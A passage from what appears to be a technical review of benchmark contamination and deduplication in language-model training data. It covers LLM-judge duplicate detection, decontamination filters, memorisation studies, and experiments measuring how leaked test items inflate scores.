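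The team tested the first judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the benchmark problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any non-duplicate category.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it falsely reports and the search covered only part of the corpus. That is plausible, but false positives could matter more than this comparison suggests, because a problem counts as having a duplicate if one of up to 500 pairs is accepted. If a judge wrongly accepted 0.5% of unrelated pairs, 92% of problems with no duplicates would appear to have one. The second judge should remove many of these errors,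 but 190 labelled pairs are too few to measure a rate that low. False positives are less of a concern for the MBPP result, since the judges accepted about 40% of the sampled pairs.

Next, the team applied published decontamination rules to the pairs that the search had found.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (shared 50-character string) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
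| GPT-3's rule (shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0% |
| Code embeddings with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Not tested | 0.20% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. The code-embedding filter removed only 0.20% of the MBPP pairs, so embeddings don't help much if the threshold is too strict for the model and the material.

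The low percentages have two causes besides weak filters. Olmo 3's developers had already run an n-gram search on parts of this data, so some of the matches that such filters find easily may already have been missing. Many of the remaining pairs share an algorithm but not a problem statement, so a filter based on wording could not be expected to match them.

### Whether a changed instance is a duplicate

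Xin and Spiesberger et al. disagree about what a search should find. In an audit, Xin counts removing a changed instance as a mistake. Spiesberger et al. consider a training item a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item.

Version D has a different answer from T, so it is legitimate practice material by Xin's standard. But it is a duplicate by the functional definition, because anyone who has learned to solve D can solve T by subtracting 30 and 6 from 48.

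The choice of standard can greatly change both the measured precision of a search and the measured prevalence of leakage. Suppose a search returns 100 training problems, of which 10 are paraphrases like C, 70 are changed instances like D, and 20 are unrelated. Its precision is 10% by Xin's standard and 80% by the functional one. Similarly, if 5 questions in a 50-question benchmark have a paraphrase in the training data and another 35 have only a changed instance, then 10% of the benchmark has leaked by Xin's standard and 80% by the functional one.

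Published results differ in the direction this would predict. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60–85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, whereas Xin found that the policy with a threshold of 0.80 had a precision of 16%. The definition can't account for the whole difference, because the two studies used different embedding models and searched for different kinds of problem. We also can't recalculate Xin's 52 wrong removals under the other definition, because that total combines changed instances with related and unrelated problems.

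Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model classify all 1,150 of their confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs.

| Relation of training item to benchmark item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
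| Logical complement of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four rows, 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, are restatements or translations. Counting only these pairs would lower the 75.9% figure for CodeForces, because its roughly 312 such pairs cover at most two thirds of the 468 problems, and fewer if some problems have several. The filters would also appear somewhat more effective. If every CodeForces pair that GPT-4's rule removed was a restatement, the rule removed 24% of the restatements, compared with 6.5% of all pairs.

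The broader categories require difficult judgments. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training problem, which is to find the largest sum of any consecutive run in a list of integers. The benchmark problem is a special case of the training problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Someone who knows the general algorithm but doesn't think of that conversion won't solve the benchmark problem, so it is doubtful that seeing the training problem is enough. For CodeForces, the judge was given an even looser criterion, which was whether exposure to the training problem could help with the test problem.

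The main argument for the functional definition is that a benchmark is meant to measure performance on new problems. The team's training experiments give this argument mixed support. On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised scores on the benchmark but not on a related one, while similar texts that weren't duplicates brought little or no gain. The other two benchmarks didn't show this pattern. The main argument against the functional definition is that it can count ordinary teaching as leakage. A child who practises subtraction on stories about bakers and then solves T has learned the skill that T tests. In elementary arithmetic, almost any good training set contains, for each test question, a problem solved the same way, so a strict version of this definition would leave little usable data.

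Yang and colleagues had left this question open in 2023. They found a GSM8K training problem about the ages of Diane, Alex and Allison that had the same structure as a test problem about Emil, his father and his brother. They suspected that models trained on such pairs would memorise the solution pattern and do poorly on problems that didn't fit it, but they didn't classify the pair as contamination.

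A study can avoid depending on either answer by reporting changed instances separately from paraphrases. A developer could then remove the paraphrases and keep the changed instances, while someone interpreting a benchmark score could take both into account.

### Translations

Embedding searches can find translations if the embedding model places equivalent texts in different languages close together. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the standard model found almost none of the Chinese translations, while the multilingual one found nearly all of them. The judge also recognised them reliably. But the test used ready-made pairs, so it didn't measure how often a search of a large corpus would retrieve a translation for the judge to check.

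Embedding models also have trouble matching code that has been translated into another programming language. On HumanEval solutions translated from Python to C, two embedding models scored 0.438 and 0.774, while the language-model judge scored 0.974. On paraphrased Python, they scored 0.903, 0.938 and 0.995, respectively.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a C-style version of an MBPP function that computes the volume of a sphere. It uses the same formula as the Python original but returns the wrong volume, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. The judge still labelled the two as equivalent, which is reasonable when checking for leakage, since the formula gives the right answer in Python.

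Translations between natural languages made up less than 2% of the pairs for either benchmark. They may be rare in Olmo 3's data, or the search may have missed many of them. Xin's audit doesn't help settle this because it covered only English.

### The cost of searching a whole corpus

Embedding usually takes most of the computation. Tirumala and colleagues needed about 888 GPU-hours to embed 400 billion tokens with a 125-million-parameter model. Spiesberger and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and took about two days to embed 260 gigabytes of data on eight high-end GPUs. At the same speed, embedding the full pretraining corpus on those GPUs would have taken about half a year. A developer can reuse the embeddings for later benchmarks but has to store them. If each embedding has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the roughly 350 million texts in the search by Spiesberger and colleagues would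 need 2.9 terabytes.

The number of judgments depends on the size of the benchmark and on k, not on the size of the corpus. With k = 100, checking GSM8K takes 131,900 judgments. Judging every CodeForces problem against all 350 million texts would take about 164 billion.

A smaller judge would need less compute for each judgment. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models on the larger judge's labels. The one for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates in a test set, with a precision of 98%. Duplicates made up a quarter of that test set, but the team estimates that only about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. The model wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicates, or 0.7%. At that error rate, if it judged the whole corpus without an embedding search first, only about one in twenty of the pairs it flagged would be duplicates.

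## What deduplication removes and what it does to the trained model

Most duplicates in a training corpus are adverts, page templates and reprinted news that have nothing to do with benchmarks. Removing them affects how much text a model memorises and how well it predicts new text. Lee and colleagues published the founding study of these effects in 2021. Later work supports their main result on memorisation but casts doubt on the idea that removing more duplicates keeps improving a corpus.

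### Duplicates in four standard corpora

Lee and colleagues searched four English corpora, using MinHash to find near-duplicate documents and a suffix array to find repeated runs of at least 50 tokens.

| Corpus | Size | Training documents that are near-duplicates | Training tokens in repeated runs | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 360 million web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
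| RealNews | 31 million news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| One Billion Word | 30 million sentences | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B (English) | 2.9 million Wikipedia pages | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

The developers of C4 and RealNews had already removed some repeats by hashing, so the rows for those datasets cover only the repeats that hashing missed. The two methods overlapped heavily on C4, but the suffix array found little in One Billion Word because most of the sentences are too short for it. In Wikipedia, the suffix array found more than near-duplicate matching did, presumably because pages share passages without being copies of one another.

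The suffix-array figures are probably conservative. The team checked repeated runs of only 25 tokens by hand and found no false matches, but still doubled the minimum length to 50 tokens for safety.

Much of the removed text came from templates. One website contributed 4,883 pages to C4, all of them near-duplicates. Two pages right at the similarity threshold advertised parking near different restaurants, Pop Tacos and Il Sole, in almost the same words, so deleting one loses only a fact of little use.

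The last column of the table matters most for measurement. About one in seven RealNews validation articles had a near-duplicate in the training set. When a text occurred in both sets, Lee and colleagues kept the validation copy and deleted the training copy, so their procedure, unlike ordinary deduplication, also removed leakage.

### Memorised text and perplexity

The team trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version, for about two epochs (passes over the data). Each model then generated text, either without a prompt or by continuing the first 32 tokens of a real document. A generated token counted as memorised if it was part of a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. The table shows the share of memorised tokens after one epoch.

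| Starting text | Original C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Validation document with a duplicate in training | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Validation document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

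When the models generated text without a prompt, either kind of deduplication cut memorised output by about a factor of ten. The third row shows that removing near-duplicates made no difference to documents that had none, so the drop came from removing copies rather than from a general change in the model. The memorised passages were mostly adverts, and Lee and colleagues did not try to separate harmless repetition from the kind that exposes private data.

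The other measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. The models trained on the three datasets had similar perplexity on the full C4 validation set and on the validation documents without duplicates. On validation documents with a duplicate in the original training set, the two models trained on deduplicated data had clearly higher perplexity.

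That comparison is good evidence of leakage because it tests all the models on the same validation texts. If duplicated pages were merely easier to predict, every model would have done better on them. The original model's extra advantage must have come from training on the copies. A developer who used this validation set to choose between models would have favoured the one that memorised more.

Figures for models that others had already released are harder to interpret. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on One Billion Word, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with near-duplicates in the training set and 23.6 on unique ones. Some of that gap could be because the duplicated sentences are more predictable. Still, the official figure of 21.8 probably makes the model look better than it is.

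Deduplication also appeared to help with text from other sources. Removing repeated runs of text from C4 lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points. When the team trained smaller models three times with different random starting values, perplexity varied by only about 1 point, so the gain is probably real. But they trained only one large model on each version of the corpus, and they did not measure the effect on benchmark scores.

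### Deduplication at the scale of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* deduplicated its web documents in three stages. Hashing whole documents removed about two thirds of them, and MinHash removed about a quarter of the rest. Together, these two stages removed about three quarters of the documents, compared with 3% for the near-duplicate search of C4. A suffix array then cut repeated passages out of the documents that remained.

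The size of the starting pool probably explains much of the difference. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of these corpora, publishes a new snapshot every month or two, and a page that stays online can appear in dozens of them. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) measured how duplication grows with the size of the pool in DCLM-baseline, the filtered corpus from *DataComp-LM*. Near-duplicates made up 33% of the documents in a version built from a small part of the crawl and 83% in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A small sample can therefore badly understate duplication in the full corpus.

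*Olmo 3* removes the copies and then deliberately repeats some of the better documents, a step called quality-aware upsampling. How often a page occurs on the web depends on things like how many shops use the same template. Deduplicating before upsampling lets the developers choose how often a document appears in the training data.

### Why removing more can make a corpus worse

Early experiments with FineWeb, a large web corpus that Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, gave clear evidence that deduplication can be excessive. They first removed near-duplicates across all their Common Crawl snapshots, working backwards from the newest. This deleted about 90% of the text in some old snapshots, yet models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot produced much better models.

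To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013. A model trained on the small part that survived deduplication did worse than one trained on the text that was removed. The surviving pages, which appeared only in the old snapshot, contained more adverts and lists of keywords. Pages that recur in later snapshots have stayed online for years, so somebody probably thought them worth keeping. Because deduplication worked backwards from the newest snapshot and kept only one copy of each page, it had removed these better pages from the 2013 snapshot and left the worse ones.

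Fang and colleagues tested the same idea on DCLM-baseline. Its developers had deduplicated it in separate pieces, so copies in different pieces survived. Fang's team used several methods to draw samples of 138 billion tokens from the dataset's 3.8 trillion, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. The first score below is an average over 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing.

| Sampling method | 22-task score | MMLU |
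|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate the whole corpus, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep only documents with at least seven duplicates, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The random sample did better than the deduplicated one. It contains fewer than 4% of the corpus's tokens, so a document with one copy has a 4% chance of appearing in it, while a document with ten copies has about a 31% chance of appearing at least once but only a 5% chance of appearing twice or more. Random sampling is therefore more likely to include documents with many copies, and deduplicating first removes that difference. Because the sample contains few repeats, the better result did not come from the model seeing copies.

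The sample in the first row kept its copies, so it had about as many duplicates as the full corpus, and it produced the worst model. So a high copy count was a sign of a good document, but training on all the copies was a waste. The best sample included each chosen document once. It ranked documents by copy count and by a quality classifier's score, and used the worse of the two ranks for each document. The model trained on it scored 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU.

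The gap between random sampling and full deduplication is less certain than it looks from the MMLU column. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the 7-billion-parameter models were only starting to do better than that, so a small difference in training could move the score a lot. With models of about 12 billion parameters, the gap was 1.5 points (58.3 to 56.8). The deduplication software also mattered. A model trained on another group's deduplicated version of the same corpus scored 43.6 on the 22 tasks, closer to the random sample's 44.4 than to the 41.7 in the table. Leakage could also explain the gap, because a benchmark question with many copies on the web is more likely to enter a random sample than a deduplicated one.

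Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, propose using repetition as a quality filter. They combined existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, ran MinHash over each combination, and kept one document from each group of near-duplicates that spanned at least two corpora. They reason that each corpus has its own filters, so a page that passed several of them is less likely to be junk that one filter missed. The method needs almost no extra computation, because anyone combining corpora has to run the MinHash search anyway.

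They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each version. The scores are averages on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Only documents found in at least two corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

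Comparing the last two columns tests the proposal fairly, since both come from the same deduplicated pool. Requiring agreement between corpora helped in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish and slightly lowered the score in Hindi. So in Turkish and Hindi, the gains over the best single corpus came mainly from combining the corpora.

The corpora are also less independent than the argument requires. CulturaX draws partly on the multilingual version of C4, another of the sources, so agreement between those two may only mean that a page taken from C4 remained in CulturaX. Alrashed and Orabona also point out that agreement is not necessary for quality. ArabicWeb24 was the best single Arabic corpus, yet 94% of its documents survived deduplication against the others, so most of its good pages had no match in them.

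### How models learn from copies that are not identical

Removing exact copies would be enough to limit memorisation if a model memorised a passage only by seeing it repeated word for word. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much edited copies contribute. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. Generate realistic passages of exactly 100 tokens, called canaries.
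2. Toss a coin for each canary. On heads, add the canary and several edited copies of it to a training set. On tails, leave them all out.
3. Continue training an existing language model on that set.
4. Use the probabilities the model gives to each canary to guess whether it was in the training set. The better the model has memorised the canaries, the more accurate the guesses.
5. Repeat the experiment with exact copies, and find how many of them lead to equally accurate guesses.

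The result is a ratio, ρ, the number of exact copies that would have the same effect as one edited copy. If ten edited copies have the same effect as six exact ones, ρ is 0.6. Because ρ is a ratio, it can be compared across models that memorise very different amounts overall.

With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 across four models, so two such copies had a larger effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, ρ was still between 0.13 and 0.19. The next table gives more results for one of these models, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

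| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Blocks reordered, reversing the order of 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
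| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording contributed much more to memorisation than shared meaning. Copies with 15 randomly replaced tokens increased memorisation more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements turned parts of the passage into nonsense. Differences among the paraphrases also fit this pattern. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the most original text, sharing an average of 29 four-token sequences with it, and had the highest ρ, while Llama-3-8B's shared about 8 and had the lowest ρ.

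We can apply this to the versions of item T, although T is much shorter than a canary. Version B changes one word in 26, so it would probably strengthen the model's memory of T nearly as much as an exact copy. Version D changes three words, or 12%, which suggests it would strengthen that memory about half as much as an exact copy would. It would reinforce the story's wording while supplying the wrong answer. Version C shares almost no sequences with T and should contribute very little. The usual focus on shared wording is therefore sensible for limiting verbatim memorisation. We can't tell from these experiments whether a model can learn the content of T from C.

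Edited copies are also common in deduplicated corpora. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had removed nearly half the original text by deleting near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times and looked for similar ones. On average, each passage had about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits and over 20,000 more within 50. One source was Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a single template.

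Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still miss many edited copies, because a few well-spaced edits leave no run that long. The team estimates that about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each passage would survive. The estimates are rough because the team searched 5% of the corpus and scaled up the counts. The team also chose passages with many exact copies, so a typical passage will have far fewer edited copies. But heavily repeated passages are not rare, since more than 700,000 in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times.

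In an earlier study, *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in The Pile, another public training corpus, also had at least one copy with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many edited copies as exact ones. Studies that relate memorisation to the number of exact copies in such a corpus will therefore underestimate how often the model was trained on some of the passages.

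### Whether capable models treat translations as repeats

The mosaic-memory experiments used models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and larger models might respond more to meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect of model size in the gradient, the direction training on a document would move the model's parameters. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, training on the second mostly repeats the effect of the first.

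One experiment altered each of 1,000 English web texts in several ways: swapping 5% of the characters, dropping 5% of the words, capitalising every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. It then compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of each original and its altered version with the similarity for pairs of unrelated English texts.

In weaker models, an altered text was often no closer to its original than an unrelated English text was. These models' gradients mainly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, the altered texts were consistently closer to their originals. The same change happened during training, and it took fewer steps in larger models.

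The gradient results are more compatible with the mosaic memory results than they first appear. Both studies found that small models respond mainly to surface form, and the gradient results don't show that capable models treat a translation as a full repeat. A translation's gradient can be reliably closer to the original's than an unrelated text's gradient is, and still point in a mostly different direction.

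Kazdan and colleagues also measured how quickly similar documents accumulate. They computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated corpus of educational web pages, and found each document's nearest neighbour in random samples of different sizes. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrank as the samples grew, following a power law up to about a million documents and falling much faster beyond about 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster decline began at a sample size about ten times smaller, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

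The two findings together would mean that the most capable models, which also train on the largest corpora, get less new information from each document than developers expect. The paper expresses this as an effective number of documents. Suppose that a model trains on n documents drawn at random from K distinct meanings, and that g is the typical gradient similarity between two documents with the same meaning. Training then has about the same effect as

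n / (1 + g(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, a weak model with g = 0.1 gets the equivalent of 5 million independent documents. A model with g = 1, which treats every restatement as a copy, gets only about 900,000.

The team could not test this directly, because models large enough to recognise restatements were too expensive to train. They used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they call a worst case. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely affected the smallest models but increasingly hurt the larger ones. A developer who tested a small pool only on small models would therefore overestimate how well the full-sized model would perform.

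From these runs, Kazdan and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the loss (the model's average prediction error) from compute and pool size, with an average error of 0.8%. Estimating the pool size from embeddings alone raised the error only to 0.9%. These results are for exact repeats. Applying the formula to paraphrases and translations would require knowing how similar their embeddings typically are, and the experiments did not test whether the formula holds for them.

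### When repetition costs performance

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, asked which patterns of repetition do the most damage. They used models of the same sizes, and in every run with repeats, repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens. They varied only the pattern, for example repeating 1% of the corpus 10 times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times. They measured loss on held-out text, so leakage could not affect the results.

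The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The 344-million-parameter model did worst when it saw about 4.5 million tokens of text roughly 155 times, and the 34-million-parameter model did worst when it saw only about 50,000 tokens about 1,400 times. A likely reason is that a few repeats of a large pool are almost as useful as new text, while a tiny pool takes little of the model's capacity to memorise. In between, the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it interferes with other learning. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so it isn't specific to language models.

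The worst patterns raised loss by only 1.0% to 4.2%, but that can represent a lot of wasted computation. Without repeats, loss followed the curve

L = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. More computation can reduce only the second term, and it does so slowly. For the largest model, a run without repeats would have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation, so the repeats wasted a third of it even though they made up only a tenth of the tokens. For the smallest model the waste was 19%. The team fitted the curve to just six runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, especially for the smaller models.

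The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If the trend continued, that number would be about 8 for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is 20 times the size of the largest model tested. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because at around 60 billion parameters the formula gives a worst case of one occurrence, which is no repetition.

These results suggest that the most obvious duplicates are not always the most harmful. The wedding sentence that occurs 61,036 times in C4 makes up only a few thousandths of one percent of the corpus, so training on it wastes little computation. A few million pages that each occur a moderate number of times could do more harm.

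Repeating a whole corpus evenly is much less damaging. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as training on new text. For longer training, Fang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the training settings. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline, using either new text throughout or a smaller set repeated ten times. The score on the 22 tasks, here on a scale up to 1, was 0.550 with new text and 0.489 with ten epochs. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation, raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523.

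Training for ten epochs on DCLM-baseline worked better than training for one epoch on RefinedWeb, the broader corpus from which DCLM-baseline takes the top 10% of documents. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than computation, a couple of passes over the broader corpus would probably work better, because a developer would otherwise have to repeat the smaller one many more times.

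## How much leaked duplicates raise benchmark scores

Duplicates of test questions in training data can raise a benchmark score by tens of points, but some careful experiments have found no lasting effect. The size of the effect depends largely on whether researchers test the model on the leaked questions, on rewordings of them, or on other questions from the same benchmark.

### Training on a reworded test set

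In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured something close to the worst case. They reworded the questions in three test sets and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the rewordings (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset). Then they tested the models on the original questions. For MMLU, they trained for 16 passes over the reworded questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before (%) | Score after training on rewordings (%) |
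|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2, 13 billion | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 13 billion | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 7 billion | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 13 billion | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Training on the original questions instead gave scores of 100% on all three benchmarks, so rewording removed only part of the effect. Translation removed a little more. The larger Llama model scored 80.9% on the original English MMLU questions after training on the questions and answer options in Chinese.

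The testing method probably doesn't explain these gains. On MMLU and GSM8K, the original models had five solved examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned ones had none, which should have favoured the original models.

The scores show that a model with 7 billion parameters can use what it learned from a paraphrase to answer the original question. They don't show how, because Yang and colleagues trained on rewordings of the whole test set and had no held-out questions for comparison. A model trained on over a thousand GSM8K problems presumably learns some arithmetic as well as some answers. The rewordings also made up the entire training set, a far larger share than accidental leakage would produce.

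### Scores on problems with copies in the training data

Researchers can also look for copies that occur naturally in a model's training data. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the code portions of two public corpora, The Pile and The Stack, for the reference solution to each problem in MBPP and HumanEval.

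The search measured the edit similarity between each solution and every stretch of code of the same length. It kept the 500 closest matches and scored them again with a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its variable names. Each match received the higher of the two scores, out of 100. The detector matched, for example, a test for whether all the numbers in a list are different with a test on a graph that had the same structure. Edit similarity worked better when someone had commented out a copied program, which left no syntax tree to compare.

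The Stack contained a perfect match for 104 of the 500 MBPP problems, even though its developers had removed text that matched the benchmark. StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the matched problems. Removing them from the benchmark lowered its score from 41.6% to 33.8%.

Riddell and colleagues checked whether the 104 matched problems were easier than the rest, as they might be if programmers copy simple functions most often. They used CodeGen-NL, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, which contained perfect matches for only two of the 104. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the matched problems and 19.6% of the whole benchmark, so the matched problems were harder than average for a model that had mostly not seen the solutions. If they were also harder for StarCoderBase, the 7.8-point drop understates how much the matches helped.

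This is good evidence that StarCoderBase benefited from its training data, but some of the benefit may be legitimate. The search matched solutions whether or not the problem statement was nearby, and a short function can recur because many programmers need it. Learning common functions from GitHub is useful. The syntax comparison also produced some false matches, such as a perfect score for a function that counts values of zero or less when the reference solution counts values of zero or more.

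The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a perfect match in The Pile also had one in The Stack. Similarity also predicted less reliably which HumanEval problems a model would solve. By the published percentages, StarCoderBase solved 3 of the 39 problems whose best match scored between 80 and 90, but 12 of the 60 whose best match scored below 80. If partial matches helped, it should have done better on the problems with closer matches.

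Riddell and colleagues also suggest that leakage explains much of StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia, another model trained on The Pile. The gap on MBPP shrinks from 23.8 points to 13.9 when they remove every problem with a match above 80. But they removed different problems for each model, depending on its corpus, so the two new scores cover different sets of problems. It would be fairer to score both models on the problems that neither corpus contained.

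### Fine-tuning on half a benchmark

An experiment can avoid the question of difficulty by leaking randomly chosen items. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark meant to require similar skills. The teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote out reasoning for the training items.

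The semantic duplicates differed by benchmark:

- MuSR generates each murder mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects. The team wrote new stories from the same trees, in some cases after changing one fact or all the facts about the innocent suspect. The culprit stayed the same.
- For ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, they paraphrased the text, shuffled the clues, or substituted new categories, such as shapes for colours.
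- For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and generated alternative Python solutions, which they ran against the benchmark's tests.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's training data that were most similar to the benchmark items by cosine similarity. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

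| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | New story, one fact changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| | New story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts, two sources | – | 68.6 and 65.3 | 25.1 and 26.7 |
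| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| | Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| | All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
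| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised the model's accuracy by about 20 points, equally on the half of the benchmark it had trained on and the half it had not. If it had mainly memorised culprits, it should have improved more on the half it had trained on. It seems instead to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Its accuracy was also close to its teacher's 91.6%. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, the fine-tuned models scored 81.3% to 82.5%, just below that teacher's 84.0%. Much of the gain therefore looks like distillation of the teacher's reasoning.

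This makes the held-out gain harder to interpret. The fine-tuning data contained other mysteries from the same generator but no duplicates of the held-out ones. A developer might get much the same gain by generating new mysteries and training on those, which few people would call leakage. The comparison with similar texts doesn't settle whether the gain counts as leakage, because nothing in the searched training data was much like a MuSR mystery. It shows only that fine-tuning on loosely related text doesn't help.

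Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow because accuracy on TrueDetective stayed flat, but that is weak evidence that the skill was narrow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on that benchmark, where guessing scores about 24%, so its mysteries may be too hard to show whether a model has improved at solving mysteries.

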